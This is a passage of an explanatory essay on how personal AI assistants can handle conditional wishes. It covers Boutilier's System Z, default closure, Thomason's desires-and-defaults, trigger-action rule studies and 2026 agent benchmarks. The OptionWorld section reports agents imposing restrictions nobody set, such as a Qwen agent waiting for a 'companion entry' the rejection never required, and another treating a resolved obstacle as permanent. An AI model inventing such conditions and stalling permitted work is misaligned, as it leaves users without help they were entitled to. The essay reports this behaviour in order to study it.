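Even when the agent knows that the workshop wants the part painted, it may be unable to decide what to do. Suppose that to paint the part, it has to move a piece of equipment to one of three places. The workshop's wish is consistent with an exception for each place, so the agent can't show that any of them is acceptable.

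Suppose B is ideal for the user given A, meaning that B is true in all the best A-worlds, and the assistant then learns a further fact F. If F is true in at least one of the best A-worlds, B is still ideal given both A and F, because the best worlds with both are just the best A-worlds in which F is true. This conclusion can fail only if F is false in every one of the best A-worlds. The agent in the workshop is stuck because nobody has told it that some of the best blemished parts go to the warehouse, and nobody would think to tell it.

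This matters more for a personal assistant than it did for a robot in a workshop. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, messages and accounts may know thousands of facts about a given morning, including that it's Tuesday and that a parcel is due. Any of these facts might create an exception to the wish for an umbrella, so by strict logic, having more information could leave the assistant able to conclude less.

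Boutilier, in *Inaccessible Worlds and Irrelevance*, discusses the same problem for defaults, where the usual example is that "birds fly" doesn't imply that green birds fly. The suggested solution is to assume that if some other fact mattered, somebody would have mentioned it. Boutilier also observes that a fact can matter when its opposite doesn't. Someone about to cross a bridge would ignore a stranger's assurance that there will be no earthquake in the next minute, but not a warning that there will be one. Similarly, learning that the user is driving overturns the advice about the umbrella, but learning that the user is on foot doesn't.

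### More specific wishes come first

The assistant therefore needs to assume that facts the user didn't mention don't change the preference, while still respecting the exceptions the user did mention. It can handle the exceptions by specificity, which means that when two rules conflict, the one with the more specific condition applies. "Rain and driving" is more specific than "rain" because it covers only some of the cases of rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* gives the example of bats. Mammals normally don't fly, bats normally do, and baby bats don't, so we conclude that Stellaluna, a baby bat, doesn't fly.

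Wishes can form the same kind of chain. In Boutilier's example, someone prefers coffee, but prefers tea if the urn is empty and the coffee will be delayed, and prefers coffee again, despite the delay, if it's late at night.

Boutilier (1992) points out in *What is a Default Priority?* that several earlier systems let people assign priorities to rules by hand but don't explain why one rule should have a higher priority than another. A user with two hundred stored preferences also wouldn't want to rank them by hand. System Z, a method the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1990, works out the order from the rules themselves. Pearl designed it for defaults about what normally happens, and Boutilier applies it to preferences.

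### System Z, step by step

System Z sorts the rules into levels, then uses the levels to rank the worlds. A world breaks the rule "if A, then B" when A is true in it and B is false, and confirms the rule when both are true. A rule goes in level 0 if some world confirms it without breaking any rule on the list. System Z then removes the level 0 rules and repeats the test on the rest to find level 1, and so on until the list is empty.

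With the user's three wishes about umbrellas (taking the one about driving to be about driving in the rain), the levels come out as follows:

| Rule | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 0 | A dry day without an umbrella confirms it and breaks nothing |
| An umbrella if it's raining | 1 | Every world that confirms it breaks "no umbrella", but once that rule is off the list, a rainy walk with an umbrella breaks nothing |
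| No umbrella if it's raining and I'm driving | 2 | Every world that confirms it breaks "an umbrella if it's raining", so it has to wait until that rule is off the list |

Within a chain of exceptions, more specific rules get higher levels. System Z assigns these levels by checking which rules can be satisfied together, without any information about what the words mean.

Next it ranks the worlds, where a lower rank is better. A world that breaks no rule gets rank 0. Any other world gets a rank one higher than the highest level among the rules it breaks.

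| World | Highest-level rule it breaks | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, no umbrella | None | 0 |
| Dry, umbrella | No umbrella (level 0) | 1 |
| Rain, walking, umbrella | No umbrella (level 0) | 1 |
| Rain, walking, no umbrella | An umbrella if it's raining (level 1) | 2 |
| Rain, driving, no umbrella | An umbrella if it's raining (level 1) | 2 |
| Rain, driving, umbrella | No umbrella if it's raining and I'm driving (level 2) | 3 |

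To get advice, the assistant picks out the worlds that fit the facts and looks for the lowest rank. On a rainy walk, having the umbrella is rank 1 and not having it is rank 2, so the user should take it. On a rainy drive, not having it is rank 2 and having it is rank 3, so the user should leave it. Knowing that it's Tuesday doesn't change the advice, because no rule mentions Tuesdays, so each Tuesday world has the same rank as the matching world on any other day. This method also solves the problem of the blemished part, because each world gets the best rank that the rules allow. Some of the best-ranked worlds with a blemished part are therefore ones where the part is bound for the warehouse, so the agent can paint it.

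Boutilier proves that System Z gives the same conclusions as choosing the ranking that places every world as high as the user's statements permit. Rational closure, another well-known method, is also equivalent to System Z.

The work is modest. Each round removes at least one rule, so 100 rules require at most 5,050 tests. Each test checks whether a certain combination of facts is possible.

The sorting also detects contradictions. If rules remain on the list and none of them passes the test, no ranking can satisfy them all. This happens with the user who wants an umbrella in the rain, doesn't want one when driving in the rain, and would rather drive when it rains. Every world that confirms one of these wishes violates another, so the sorting stops. The assistant can then show the user the conflicting sentences before it next rains.

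### When neither wish is more specific

Specificity doesn't settle every conflict. Suppose a user wants an aisle seat on long flights and a window seat on morning flights, and the assistant is booking a long morning flight. Neither condition is a special case of the other. Both rules are in level 0, and either seat breaks one of them, so both seats get rank 1.

The *Non-monotonic Logic* entry describes two policies for such ties. A credulous reasoner accepts any conclusion supported by at least one reasonable way of applying the rules, and a skeptical reasoner accepts only conclusions supported by all of them. The skeptical policy seems right for an assistant that can ask the user. If the user can't be reached and the flight is filling up, the credulous policy at least gets a seat booked, since either seat meets a wish the user has expressed.

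System Z can also miss an exception that a person would notice. Suppose a user wants a 7 o'clock alarm on workdays and no alarm on days with a client visit. Client visits are normally on workdays, so most people would treat the second wish as an exception to the first. But this link is a default about the world, not one of the user's wishes, so the preference rules don't include it, and System Z puts both wishes in level 0 and leaves a tie. If client visits were always on workdays, the assistant could add that as a fixed fact. No possible world would then have a client visit on a day off, and the wish about client visits would move up to level 1.

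### A preference nobody stated

The ranks again imply that the user would rather walk than drive when it rains. Driving without an umbrella gets rank 2 because it violates the preference "an umbrella if it's raining", even though the user said not to take one when driving.

System Z doesn't cause this. As with the extra facts above, a fact can overturn a conclusion about A-worlds only if it is false in all the best ones. So whenever a user states an exception to an ideal preference, they also imply that they'd ideally avoid the exceptional situation. This is sometimes right, since the coffee drinker who wants tea when the urn is empty would presumably prefer a full urn. But the same person wants coffee despite the delay if it's late at night, which implies that if there has to be a delay, they would rather it weren't late at night, though they may never have thought about it.

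Rewording the wish as "an umbrella if it's raining and I'm not driving" removes the unwanted conclusion, but System Z then produces another. Driving in the rain without an umbrella now breaks no rule and gets rank 0, while walking with an umbrella still breaks "no umbrella" and gets rank 1. The assistant concludes that the user prefers to drive when it rains. The reworded wishes don't logically imply this, but it follows from System Z's ranking because nothing the user said counts against driving. An assistant that can order taxis would then act differently depending on which of two nearly identical sentences the user typed. It would be safer for the assistant to use the ranking only to decide about the umbrella, which is what the wishes were about, and to ask the user about the car.

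The same oddity appears in David Lewis's logic of counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Delgrande recalls one of Lewis's examples in *Weak Conditional Logics of Normality*. If John had gone to the party, it would have been good, but if John and Mary had both gone, it wouldn't have been. In Lewis's logic, it follows that if John had gone, Mary wouldn't have. Most readers find this strange, because the two presumably decide for themselves. Delgrande also gives an example about defaults. Normally one doesn't eat with one's fingers, but one does when eating asparagus. Normally one uses a napkin, but not when there are none left. Rational closure implies that if there are napkins left, nobody is eating asparagus.

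Delgrande reads "if A, then B" as a rule that lets us conclude B from A, but not reason backwards from the absence of B. Formally, the rule compares the set of all worlds with A and B to the set of all worlds with A but without B. This comparison carries over to any smaller group of cases unless a more specific rule reverses it. On this reading, the user's wishes imply taking an umbrella on a rainy walk and not taking one on a rainy drive, but they imply nothing about whether to drive.

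The drawback is that the basic logic lacks many ordinary inferences, such as the step from "B, given A" and "C, given A" to "B and C, given A". An assistant would have trouble without this step, since someone who wants an aisle seat and a vegetarian meal on long flights surely wants both on the same flight. Delgrande wrote about what normally happens rather than what people want, and left open which everyday sentences are better read as one-way rules, but wishes with exceptions look like good candidates.

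### Outcomes the user didn't mention

System Z gives each world the best rank it can, so it treats whatever the user hasn't mentioned as acceptable. Tan and Pearl assumed instead that such outcomes are neither wanted nor unwanted.

Boutilier's main argument against neutrality is that it would place "unnecessary and unjustified" restrictions on the agent. Given a situation, the agent should aim for one of the most preferred worlds that fit it. Suppose it knows only that the workshop wants the blemished part painted. If every world with a painted part is equally good, the agent may get it painted in any way. Any other assumption removes some of these worlds from the top group, perhaps those in which the equipment ends up in the corner. The agent would then have to keep the equipment out of the corner as well as paint the part, though nobody asked for that.

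Tan and Pearl also differ from Boutilier on whether there is a neutral point. Their scale has good outcomes above the point and bad ones below it. Boutilier's ranking has no such point, and neither does classical decision theory, in which an outcome is only better or worse than another. Boutilier adds that Tan and Pearl's account makes some conditional wishes imply too much. If a user prefers coffee, given that they're having coffee or tea, the account implies that having neither is bad, even though the user may be just as happy with water.

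Boutilier's argument is convincing when the options are different ways of doing the same thing, but weaker when the user's silence has some other explanation. In the story of Arabella, nobody said how bad it would be to buy the ticket and turn up without calling. System Z ranks this equal to not buying the ticket and not calling, which is the best rank the stated wishes allow. But her grandmother might well see a large difference between a surprise visit and no visit. An assistant can reasonably treat what a user hasn't mentioned as unimportant only if the user would probably have mentioned it if it mattered. That is more plausible for the position of some equipment than for a grandmother's feelings.

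### When one broken wish switches off the rest

Boutilier acknowledges a more serious flaw in System Z, the drowning effect, in which one wish that can't be met makes the system ignore unrelated ones. Wishes for an aisle seat and a vegetarian meal are both in level 0. If no aisle seats are left, every remaining flight has rank 1, with or without the meal, so the assistant concludes that the user has no preference about the meal.

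Any exception is enough to cause this, even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the user with the umbrella also wants to leave the house by 8:00. This wish is in level 0, along with "no umbrella". On a rainy morning, the best the user can do is take the umbrella, which breaks "no umbrella" and gives rank 1. Taking the umbrella and leaving at 8:30 also gives rank 1. So whenever it rains, the assistant gives the right advice about the umbrella but treats leaving late as no worse than leaving on time. On a rainy drive, the best available rank is 2, so wishes in both level 0 and level 1 no longer have any effect.

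This happens because a world's rank depends only on the highest-level rule it breaks, however many others it breaks too. One fix is to count violations. Boutilier describes a system by the philosopher John Horty that prefers situations that violate fewer instructions, so a flight with only the wrong seat beats one with the wrong seat and the wrong meal. But counting alone doesn't give exceptions priority over general rules. On a rainy walk, taking the umbrella and leaving it at home each break one rule, so they tie. In System Z, the rules themselves determine which of them have priority, which Boutilier sees as an advantage over Horty's system.

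Boutilier's own repair combines the two ideas, using a method that Gerhard Brewka had published in 1989. The assistant goes through the rules from the highest priority to the lowest and, at each step, keeps as many as it can without contradicting the facts or the rules it has already kept. On a rainy drive it proceeds like this:

1. It keeps "no umbrella if it's raining and I'm driving", which means that the umbrella stays at home.
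2. It gives up "an umbrella if it's raining", because that contradicts step 1.
3. It keeps both "no umbrella" and "leave by 8:00", since neither causes a contradiction.

The user leaves on time without an umbrella. The same procedure keeps the vegetarian meal when the aisle seats are gone. (It doesn't remove the conclusion that the user would rather walk in the rain, which follows from the wishes themselves.)

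This procedure needs an order of priority, and Boutilier shows that the levels of System Z don't always provide a suitable one. Suppose the user adds, "On workdays, I don't want to be out in the rain without an umbrella." A dry workday confirms this wish and breaks no rule, so the wish goes in level 0, below "an umbrella if it's raining" in level 1. Yet any day that breaks the new wish also breaks the old one, so it makes no sense to give up the new wish more readily. Boutilier instead defines a rule's priority as the rank of the best world that breaks it. That is rank 2 for both wishes, so they have equal priority. The correction doesn't change the order in the original example with three rules.

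Rules of equal priority can still conflict. Suppose only two flights are left, one with an aisle seat and extra legroom but no vegetarian meal, and the other with the meal but neither seat feature. Counting satisfied wishes favors the first flight, two to one, which could be a poor choice for a vegetarian on an eleven-hour flight. Brewka's method leaves the choice open, because neither flight satisfies all the wishes that the other does. That is the better result for an assistant that can ask, since the user never said how much each wish matters.

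## Establishing whether the condition holds

On the cloudy morning, the assistant can't apply the wish "an umbrella if it's raining" directly, because it doesn't know that it's raining. It needs a way to infer rain from clouds and to withdraw that inference if the sky clears.

### Expecting rain

Boutilier has the agent work out what to expect before it considers what the user wants. The default closure of a set of facts KB, written Cl(KB), contains every statement that is true in all the most normal worlds where those facts are true. B is a goal if I(B|Cl(KB)), meaning that B is true in all the best worlds where everything in the closure is true. On the cloudy morning, the closure contains both clouds and rain. In the best worlds with both, the user has the umbrella, so having it becomes a goal. If a reliable forecast then rules out rain, the assistant recomputes the closure, which no longer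 contains rain, and withdraws its advice.

The advice can also change while the expectation of rain stays the same, for example when the user writes that they're taking the car. An assistant that distinguishes these two kinds of change can explain to the user why its advice changed.

Defaults have the same logic as preferences, so System Z can also build the normality ordering from a list of defaults, but the drowning effect occurs here too. Suppose it normally rains when it's cloudy, and the user normally takes the 8:15 train on workdays. On a cloudy workday without rain, the first default has failed. System Z then ranks missing the train as just as normal as catching it, so the assistant would stop expecting the user at the station just because it didn't rain.

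Infinitely many goals follow from a closure, since they include every logical consequence of "it's cloudy, it's raining and the user has an umbrella". Boutilier therefore looks for a sufficient condition, one that guarantees all the goals when the closure is true. In this example, the user having the umbrella is sufficient.

In this scheme, the assistant works out what to expect before it considers preferences. Once rain is in the closure, it acts as if rain were certain, however serious a mistake would be.

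### Keeping wishes out of beliefs

Because Boutilier's agent works out the closure from the normality ordering alone, the user's dislike of rain can't make the assistant expect a dry day. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason, 2000) takes a different approach that needs an explicit safeguard. It treats both beliefs and desires as default rules, and the conclusion of one rule can satisfy the condition of another. A rule "if A, then C" applies when the reasoner has established A and nothing contradicts C. The reasoner applies rules until no more apply, and the resulting set of conclusions is an extension. Conflicting rules can produce several extensions.

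Thomason's example is a hiker with three rules:

- It's going to rain. (belief)
- If it rains, I'll get wet. (belief)
- Even if it rains, I wouldn't like to get wet. (desire)

Once the hiker has concluded that it will rain, the other two rules both apply, and they contradict each other. If they had equal standing, there would be two extensions, and in one the hiker would stay dry simply by wanting to. Thomason prevents this by giving belief rules priority. A desire rule can't apply if belief rules whose conditions already hold imply the opposite. This leaves only the extension where the hiker gets wet.

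Beliefs take priority over wishes even though they're defeasible. Thomason describes someone who is away from home, believes their umbrella is at home, and would like to have it in an hour. If the wish could override the belief, waiting an hour would count as a plan for getting the umbrella.

The priority rule sometimes allows more than one conclusion. Suppose the wet hiker would like to change into dry clothes but has to go home to do so, which means two extra hours of walking that the hiker wouldn't like. The hiker could defensibly conclude either that they should walk home and change or that they should stay wet and avoid the walk. Both conclusions are consistent with all the hiker's beliefs and differ only in which wish the hiker gives up. Thomason doesn't expect the logic to determine which to choose. An assistant could present both options to the user, who knows whether wet clothes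 are worse than a long walk.

When beliefs conflict, the assistant should instead choose the most plausible ones first, and then the best plan given those. Suppose the calendar implies that the user is driving today, but a message from yesterday implies that the car is at the garage. The assistant shouldn't assume that the user is driving just because that would make the morning easier. Thomason warns against choosing between conflicting beliefs by how good the resulting plans are, since the better plan may rest on a false assumption. If a failed attempt would do no harm, the assistant can also try one plan and keep the other as a fallback.

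The priority of beliefs misses another kind of wishful thinking, which Thomason illustrates with coffee:

1. I'd like to have decaf.
2. I can have decaf only if it's available.
3. So decaf must be available.

The first rule is a desire and yields "I have decaf". The second is a belief and derives "decaf is available" from that. No belief contradicts the desire, so the priority rule doesn't apply. The conclusion is harmless as a description of the best outcome compatible with the reasoner's beliefs, because decaf is available in every world where the reasoner drinks it. The reasoner makes a mistake only in treating it as information about the café.

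Thomason's solution is to add planning. A candidate plan combines beliefs, wishes and a series of actions, and the reasoner keeps it only if everything in it, including that the wishes come true, follows from the beliefs and actions alone. Ordering decaf gets you decaf only if the café has it, so a reasoner can keep that plan if they believe that the café serves coffee and that places with coffee have decaf. If they have no belief about the café, they must reject the plan, because only the wish supports the conclusion that decaf is available.

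An assistant could easily make the same mistake when a user's permission is conditional. Suppose a user wants a table for two tonight if their partner is free, and the partner hasn't replied. The argument "The user wants the table, and the booking makes sense only if the partner is free, so the partner must be free" has the same form as the decaf argument and fails Thomason's test. When information is missing, the test may rule out every plan, and Thomason suggests extending the logic with actions that gather information. Here, the assistant could message the partner.

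### "When it starts raining" and "while it's raining"

An assistant that can tell whether it's raining still has to decide when to check. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) distinguishes events, which happen at a moment, from states, which last for some time. "It starts raining" is an event and "it's raining" is a state. If the assistant sends its reminder when rain starts, the user may get it at 4 a.m. If the assistant sends the reminder whenever it's raining, it has to know whether to send it once or repeat it.

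Huang and Cakmak studied how people understand rules like those on IFTTT ("if this, then that"), an online service that lets users link a trigger to an action. In their first study, 60 people read rules for a smart home and answered questions about when the actions would happen. For rules with a single event, such as the doorbell ringing, participants answered about 76% of the time that the action would start as soon as the event occurred. For rules with a single state, such as "it is raining", they answered only 37% of the time that it would start as soon as the state became true. Many thought it could start at any time while the state lasted. One participant said of rain that "it's more ambiguous as to when it can be called rain."

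People also disagreed about when actions end. For rules that turn the lights on when an event happens, such as the clock reaching 10:00, 56% of answers were that the lights would stay on. For rules that depend on a state, such as rain, the figure was 33%. Many people apparently read "if it's raining, turn the lights on" as including an instruction to turn them off afterwards. An assistant that silences a user's phone "if I'm in a meeting" must likewise decide whether to turn the sound back on when the meeting ends.

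People were still confused when they wrote the rules themselves. In the second study, 42 people wrote rules for situations described to them. One task was to have the system send an email on days when the user got to work on time, by 9:00. Half of the participants wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which requires two events to happen at the same instant and does nothing for someone who arrives at 8:50. Another task was to keep the heating off unless it was below 40°F outside. Thirty-three people wrote a rule that turned the heating on in the cold, but only six of them added a rule to turn it off again.

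A later study with 153 participants, *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019), identified ten classes of errors in such rules, including timing errors. Most classes made it harder for people to predict what a rule would do. Better wording may help. Zancanaro et al. (2022) found in a small qualitative study that using "when" for events and "while" for states helped people tell the two apart.

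The umbrella reminder needs both an event and a state. The event is that the user is about to leave, and the state is that rain is likely before they get home. People understand such combinations fairly well when reading them. In 85% of answers about these rules in Huang and Cakmak's first study, participants expected the action to happen at the event if the state held. But in the second study, only 12 of 42 people wrote a correct combination for the email task. So the assistant should translate the user's request into an event and a state, then read the result back to the user, for example, "I'll check the forecast ten minutes before you leave and remind you if rain is likely before you get home."

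### Watching a condition for days

Some conditions take days or weeks to come true, as in "book the appointment if a slot opens" or "complain if the refund hasn't arrived by Friday". Psychologists call the ability to remember an intention and act on it at the right time prospective memory. Language models are worse at this than at recall. In *TriggerBench*, a test published in 2026, models could retrieve information from about 100,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) almost perfectly when asked, but their performance declined sharply when they had to detect a trigger and act unprompted.

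*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) ran models through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent had to continue an everyday activity, decide whether any of its pending tasks was due, and choose whether to check sources such as the clock or the email inbox. The best setup scored 65.1% on a measure that penalizes both missed tasks and false alarms. Prompting agents every 30 minutes to consider checking helped most with tasks whose cue was hidden in a source other than the clock, but agents still completed only 15.8% of those tasks. The prompts also led to many more actions at the wrong time. Some agents waited too long and others acted too readily, and no single setup was best for every model.

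In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in October 2026 that is closer to a personal assistant's work. It has eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days and containing 24 problems. The agent gets broad responsibility for matters such as insurance, housing or childcare, but no list of the problems. In one case, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although a bank receipt shows the payment. The agent has to notice the mismatch, consult the parties once it has permission, and complete an approved action by day 37. It starts a new conversation each day with its saved notes, the conditions it has chosen to watch and any replies to earlier actions. The agent succeeds only if the simulation confirms that it resolved the problem or preserved an option the user would have lost.

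Six systems each went through every world three times. The table gives the share of problems that each system correctly identified in time, acted on in time, and solved:

| System | Identified | Acted on | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (in Codex) | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
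| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

Astra ran in a different setup from the other five, so its lead may not be due to the model alone. Still, the gap between the first two columns shows that the systems often judged a situation correctly but didn't act on it. Grok identified about half of the problems in time but acted on little more than a quarter. In almost half of the failures across all systems, the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline.

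Some agents failed to notice that an obstacle had gone. A Gemini agent managing a food business saw that an inspection overlapped with a pickup and tried to ask about it on day 10, when the contact was unavailable. By day 15 the contact was back and the deadline was a week away, but the agent never asked again, treating the contact's unavailability as permanent.

Other agents waited for conditions that nobody had set. On day 19, a Qwen agent's request for a rent review was rejected with a message that the evidence didn't match the procedure. The agent guessed that another record was missing and saved the note "retry after a companion entry". On day 24 it reported that it hadn't retried because no such entry had arrived, although the rejection had never required one. Self-imposed restrictions like this were the main problem in 18.9% of the failures that Zhang and colleagues classified.

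In Boutilier's terms, the Qwen agent took a conclusion that belonged in the closure and saved it with the known facts. It then stays until someone removes it, whereas in the closure it would disappear once the evidence for it did. The assistant should therefore store each condition with its source, so that it can later tell a user's instruction from its own guess. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max a false note forbidding contact with the relevant party. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with the note unchanged, in 8 of 60 with the note reworded, and in all 60 with the note corrected. Even with the corrected note, it made no contact where a real rule forbade it.

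Reminders were less effective. At two points where an agent had stalled, Zhang and colleagues told it to review its unfinished work and consider following up or retrying. The agent took a useful step in one of three attempts at each point, but solved the problem in only one of the six. In another, it restarted the work in time but finished on day 27, five days after the deadline. Six attempts are too few for a general estimate, but the late finish suggests that an assistant watching a condition should also record how long the resulting action will take.

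### How a language model tests a condition

A language model following an if-then rule may first test the condition and then choose the action, or it may do both in one inseparable step. We can't tell which from its answers alone. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) looked inside three small open models in August 2026, using the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat".

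A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for each token. In activation patching, researchers copy these numbers at one layer from one run of the model into another run and see whether the answer changes. Thavarasa and Sukumar used four prompts:

| Rule | Number | Condition | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Above 5 | True | Dog |
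| Original | 5 or below | False | Cat |
| Swapped (cat if above 5, otherwise dog) | Above 5 | True | Cat |
| Swapped | 5 or below | False | Dog |

They patched numbers from the other three prompts into the first. The two swapped prompts are the informative ones, because they reverse which answer word goes with a true condition. If a layer carries only the truth of the condition, patching from the third prompt changes nothing, since the condition is true in both, while patching from the fourth changes the answer to "cat". If the layer carries the answer word instead, patching from the third prompt changes the answer and patching from the fourth doesn't.

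In Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, layers 20 to 22 followed the condition almost perfectly, but the results reversed from layer 23 on. Thavarasa and Sukumar found a middle layer that carried the truth of the condition in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language, and the other narrowly missed their threshold. They also found such layers for other conditions, including whether a letter is a vowel.

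They then looked for a general router, a part of the model that turns "true" or "false" into whichever answer the rule assigns to it. They trained a small adjustment to the model's internal numbers that swapped "dog" and "cat" every time on new examples. But when they applied it to a rule with "fox" and "owl", it swapped the answers at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, the same adjustment worked on dog-and-cat rules written in Tamil and Chinese, so it depended on the answer words, not the language of the rule. Without the fox-and-owl check, they would have concluded they had found a router in all three models.

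The test of the condition therefore appears to be a separate step in these models. The evidence against a router is weaker, because other methods might still find one. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, and frontier models may work differently. The rule was also much simpler than what a user would say to an assistant, since the prompt contained the number and the model didn't have to deal with uncertainty, exceptions or waiting. If the result holds for larger models, though, developers could read off whether a model has judged a condition true before it acts, and catch cases where the action doesn't match the judgment.

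### Running the rule as a program

Developers can also take the choice of action away from the model. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out plans written in ordinary language with a few keywords, including IF, GOTO (jump to another step) and FORALL (repeat for every item). At an IF step, the program uses a language model to judge whether the condition is satisfied, then runs the instruction if it is and moves on to the next step if it isn't. The model can't omit the instruction or skip ahead, but because it judges the condition, it can still treat a wish as a fact.

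GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 58.3% of a set of scheduling problems when it answered directly, 46.9% when it tried to follow a written plan, and 81.1% when RunAgent ran the plan. Part of the gain came from checking each step against the task's constraints, since the score fell to 75.4% without these checks. On trip planning, RunAgent reached only 14.7%, compared with 3.1% for GPT-4o alone. None of these tests measures the IF step alone, and newer models may gain less from such support.

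For a personal assistant, the explicit step would help most when a model recognizes that a condition is true and then does nothing, as Grok often did in *OptionWorld*. It wouldn't have helped the Qwen agent, which would have written "IF a companion entry arrives" into its plan and still waited. An IF step checks its condition only when the program reaches it, so a standing instruction needs something else to start the program at the right moment, such as a timer or a message from the weather service.

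The test can sometimes be code too. RunAgent lets the user assign a step to a program, an external tool or the language model. A few lines of code can check for "rain forecast between 8:00 and 18:00" the same way every morning. "If the client seems unhappy" needs a model's judgment, so the assistant should keep the messages it relied on so that the user can check them.

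## Separating what the assistant can change from what it must accept

So far, the assistant has chosen its goals by considering the best worlds in which everything it knows and expects is true, and adopting as goals whatever else is true in them. This gave the right advice on the cloudy morning, but only because the assistant didn't know whether the user had the umbrella. If it had known that the umbrella was still in the cupboard, it would have considered only worlds where the umbrella was there, and would not have advised the user to take it.

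Boutilier illustrates the problem with the example of a robot that gets an office ready before its user arrives. The robot can bring coffee or tea and turn the thermostat up or down. The user wants tea and a high thermostat setting when it rains, and coffee and a low setting otherwise. This morning it's overcast, the thermostat is low and there are no drinks in the office. The robot expects rain, because it normally rains when it's overcast.

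The default closure, which adds what the robot expects to what it knows, settles all five facts: it's overcast, it will rain, the thermostat is low, there's no tea and there's no coffee. Only one world fits these facts, so it is the best one that does, and the robot concludes that it should change nothing. Yet a rainy morning with no tea and a cold office is as bad as any in the user's ranking. The same thing can happen with any known fact A, because A is true in all the best A-worlds, which makes I(A|A) a law of the logic.

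According to Boutilier, much of the work on the logic of obligation follows the slogan "do the best consistent with what you know", and it can go wrong in the same way. Once Arabella's last train has gone, for example, it's right to conclude that she shouldn't call her grandmother. But if she hasn't bought a ticket yet and still can, she should buy one and then call, rather than conclude that she should stay at home.

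### Three degrees of control

Boutilier divides the basic facts into those the agent can make true or false and those it can't. The robot controls the coffee, the tea and the thermostat, but not the clouds or the rain. A statement that combines several facts may depend on both kinds, so there are three possibilities:

| Statement | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | However the uncontrollable facts turn out, the agent can make the statement true and can make it false | The user has tea or coffee |
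| Influenceable | The agent can do both for at least one way the uncontrollable facts could turn out | The user is out in the rain without an umbrella |
| Uninfluenceable | The agent can never change whether the statement is true | It's overcast and raining |

On a dry day, the statement about being out in the rain is false whatever the assistant does, but on a wet day the assistant can make it true by withholding the umbrella or false by providing it.

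An agent can control a statement without knowing how to make it true. Take "the user has an umbrella exactly when it rains". The assistant can make this true in any weather, so it counts as controllable, but it has to do different things on wet and dry days. It therefore needs to know which kind of day it is. (Boutilier also gives a shortcut for recognizing controllable statements, which requires a set of actions that works whatever the uncontrollable facts are. That is stricter than the definition and would exclude this example.)

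### The corrected rule

The robot can't just ignore everything it knows. If the user also liked clear skies, the best worlds of all would be clear ones, and the robot would prepare the office for a day that it knows isn't coming. Boutilier's rule keeps some of the robot's knowledge and sets the rest aside:

1. Work out what to expect, using everything the agent knows.
2. Keep the expected facts that the agent can't influence, and set aside the others.
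3. Find the best worlds in which the remaining facts are true.
4. Make true every controllable statement that is true in all of those worlds.

KB is what the agent knows, and Boutilier writes UI(KB) for the facts kept at step 2. A controllable statement B is a goal if I(B|UI(KB)) holds. Boutilier calls these "complete knowledge goals" because the rule assumes that UI(KB) settles every uncontrollable fact. If the robot had no idea whether it would rain, the rule would make it assume whichever weather allowed the best outcome, so the robot would need another way to choose.

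### The office, worked through

At step 1, the robot adds rain to what it knows. At step 2, it keeps "overcast" and "rain", and sets aside the low thermostat and the missing drinks. Eight worlds remain, one for each combination of tea, coffee and heat. Boutilier assumes that the right drink matters more than the right temperature, and that having both drinks is as good as having only the right one. The eight worlds then rank as follows:

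| Drinks in the office, given rain | Thermostat high | Thermostat low |
|---|---|---|
| Tea only | Best | Second |
| Tea and coffee | Best | Second |
| Coffee only | Third | Worst |
| None | Third | Worst |

Both of the best worlds have tea and a high thermostat, so these are the robot's goals. Only one of those worlds has coffee, so coffee is neither a goal nor something to avoid. The robot can bring tea and turn up the thermostat, with or without bringing coffee. If it expected a dry day, its goals would be coffee and a low thermostat. The thermostat is already low, so it would only have to bring the coffee.

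Bringing both drinks seems wasteful, but the rule allows it because nothing in the user's ranking counts against it. Boutilier suggests choosing the smallest set of actions that meets the goals, or giving each action a penalty. The user can also prevent the waste by asking for exactly one of the two drinks, whatever the weather. The world with both drinks then drops out of the top group, and "no coffee" becomes a goal. The robot would waste only a cup, but an assistant told to get a table at either of two restaurants could meet that goal by booking both, leaving one restaurant with an empty table.

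The ranking also determines what the robot does if the kettle is broken. Tea is then outside its control, so it has to accept "no tea" as fixed, and the best remaining worlds are those ranked third. The robot turns up the thermostat but has no reason to bring coffee, because the user never said they'd want it on a rainy day without tea. Many people would want coffee in that case, so the robot should ask.

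### The old setting as evidence

The thermostat setting that the robot finds shouldn't limit its goals, but it may still be evidence about the weather. In a variation on the example, Boutilier supposes that clouds are enough to expect rain only if the thermostat is also high, because the user would have turned it up the night before, expecting rain. If the robot finds the thermostat high on an overcast morning, it concludes that it will rain. It then ignores the thermostat setting but keeps that conclusion when it works out its goals, which are again tea and a high thermostat. The thermostat is already high, so this time the robot only has to bring the tea.

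The robot has to make its predictions before it sets the controllable facts aside. If it set them aside first, it would lose its only evidence of rain.

Turning the thermostat down won't prevent rain. Boutilier treats all such links between a controllable fact and something else as evidence, not as causes, and says a fuller model should include causes too. A personal assistant faces a further difficulty because it may have changed the fact itself. A blocked-out afternoon in the calendar suggests the user wants to be left alone, unless the assistant blocked it out. The assistant should therefore keep a record of its own changes so that it doesn't mistake them for signs of what the user wants.

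### When the assistant can change the condition

In "if A, then B", A may itself be something the assistant controls. Suppose that it's raining and the user, who would rather be driven and wants an umbrella only on foot, has no lift to work. What the assistant should do depends on whether it can arrange one:

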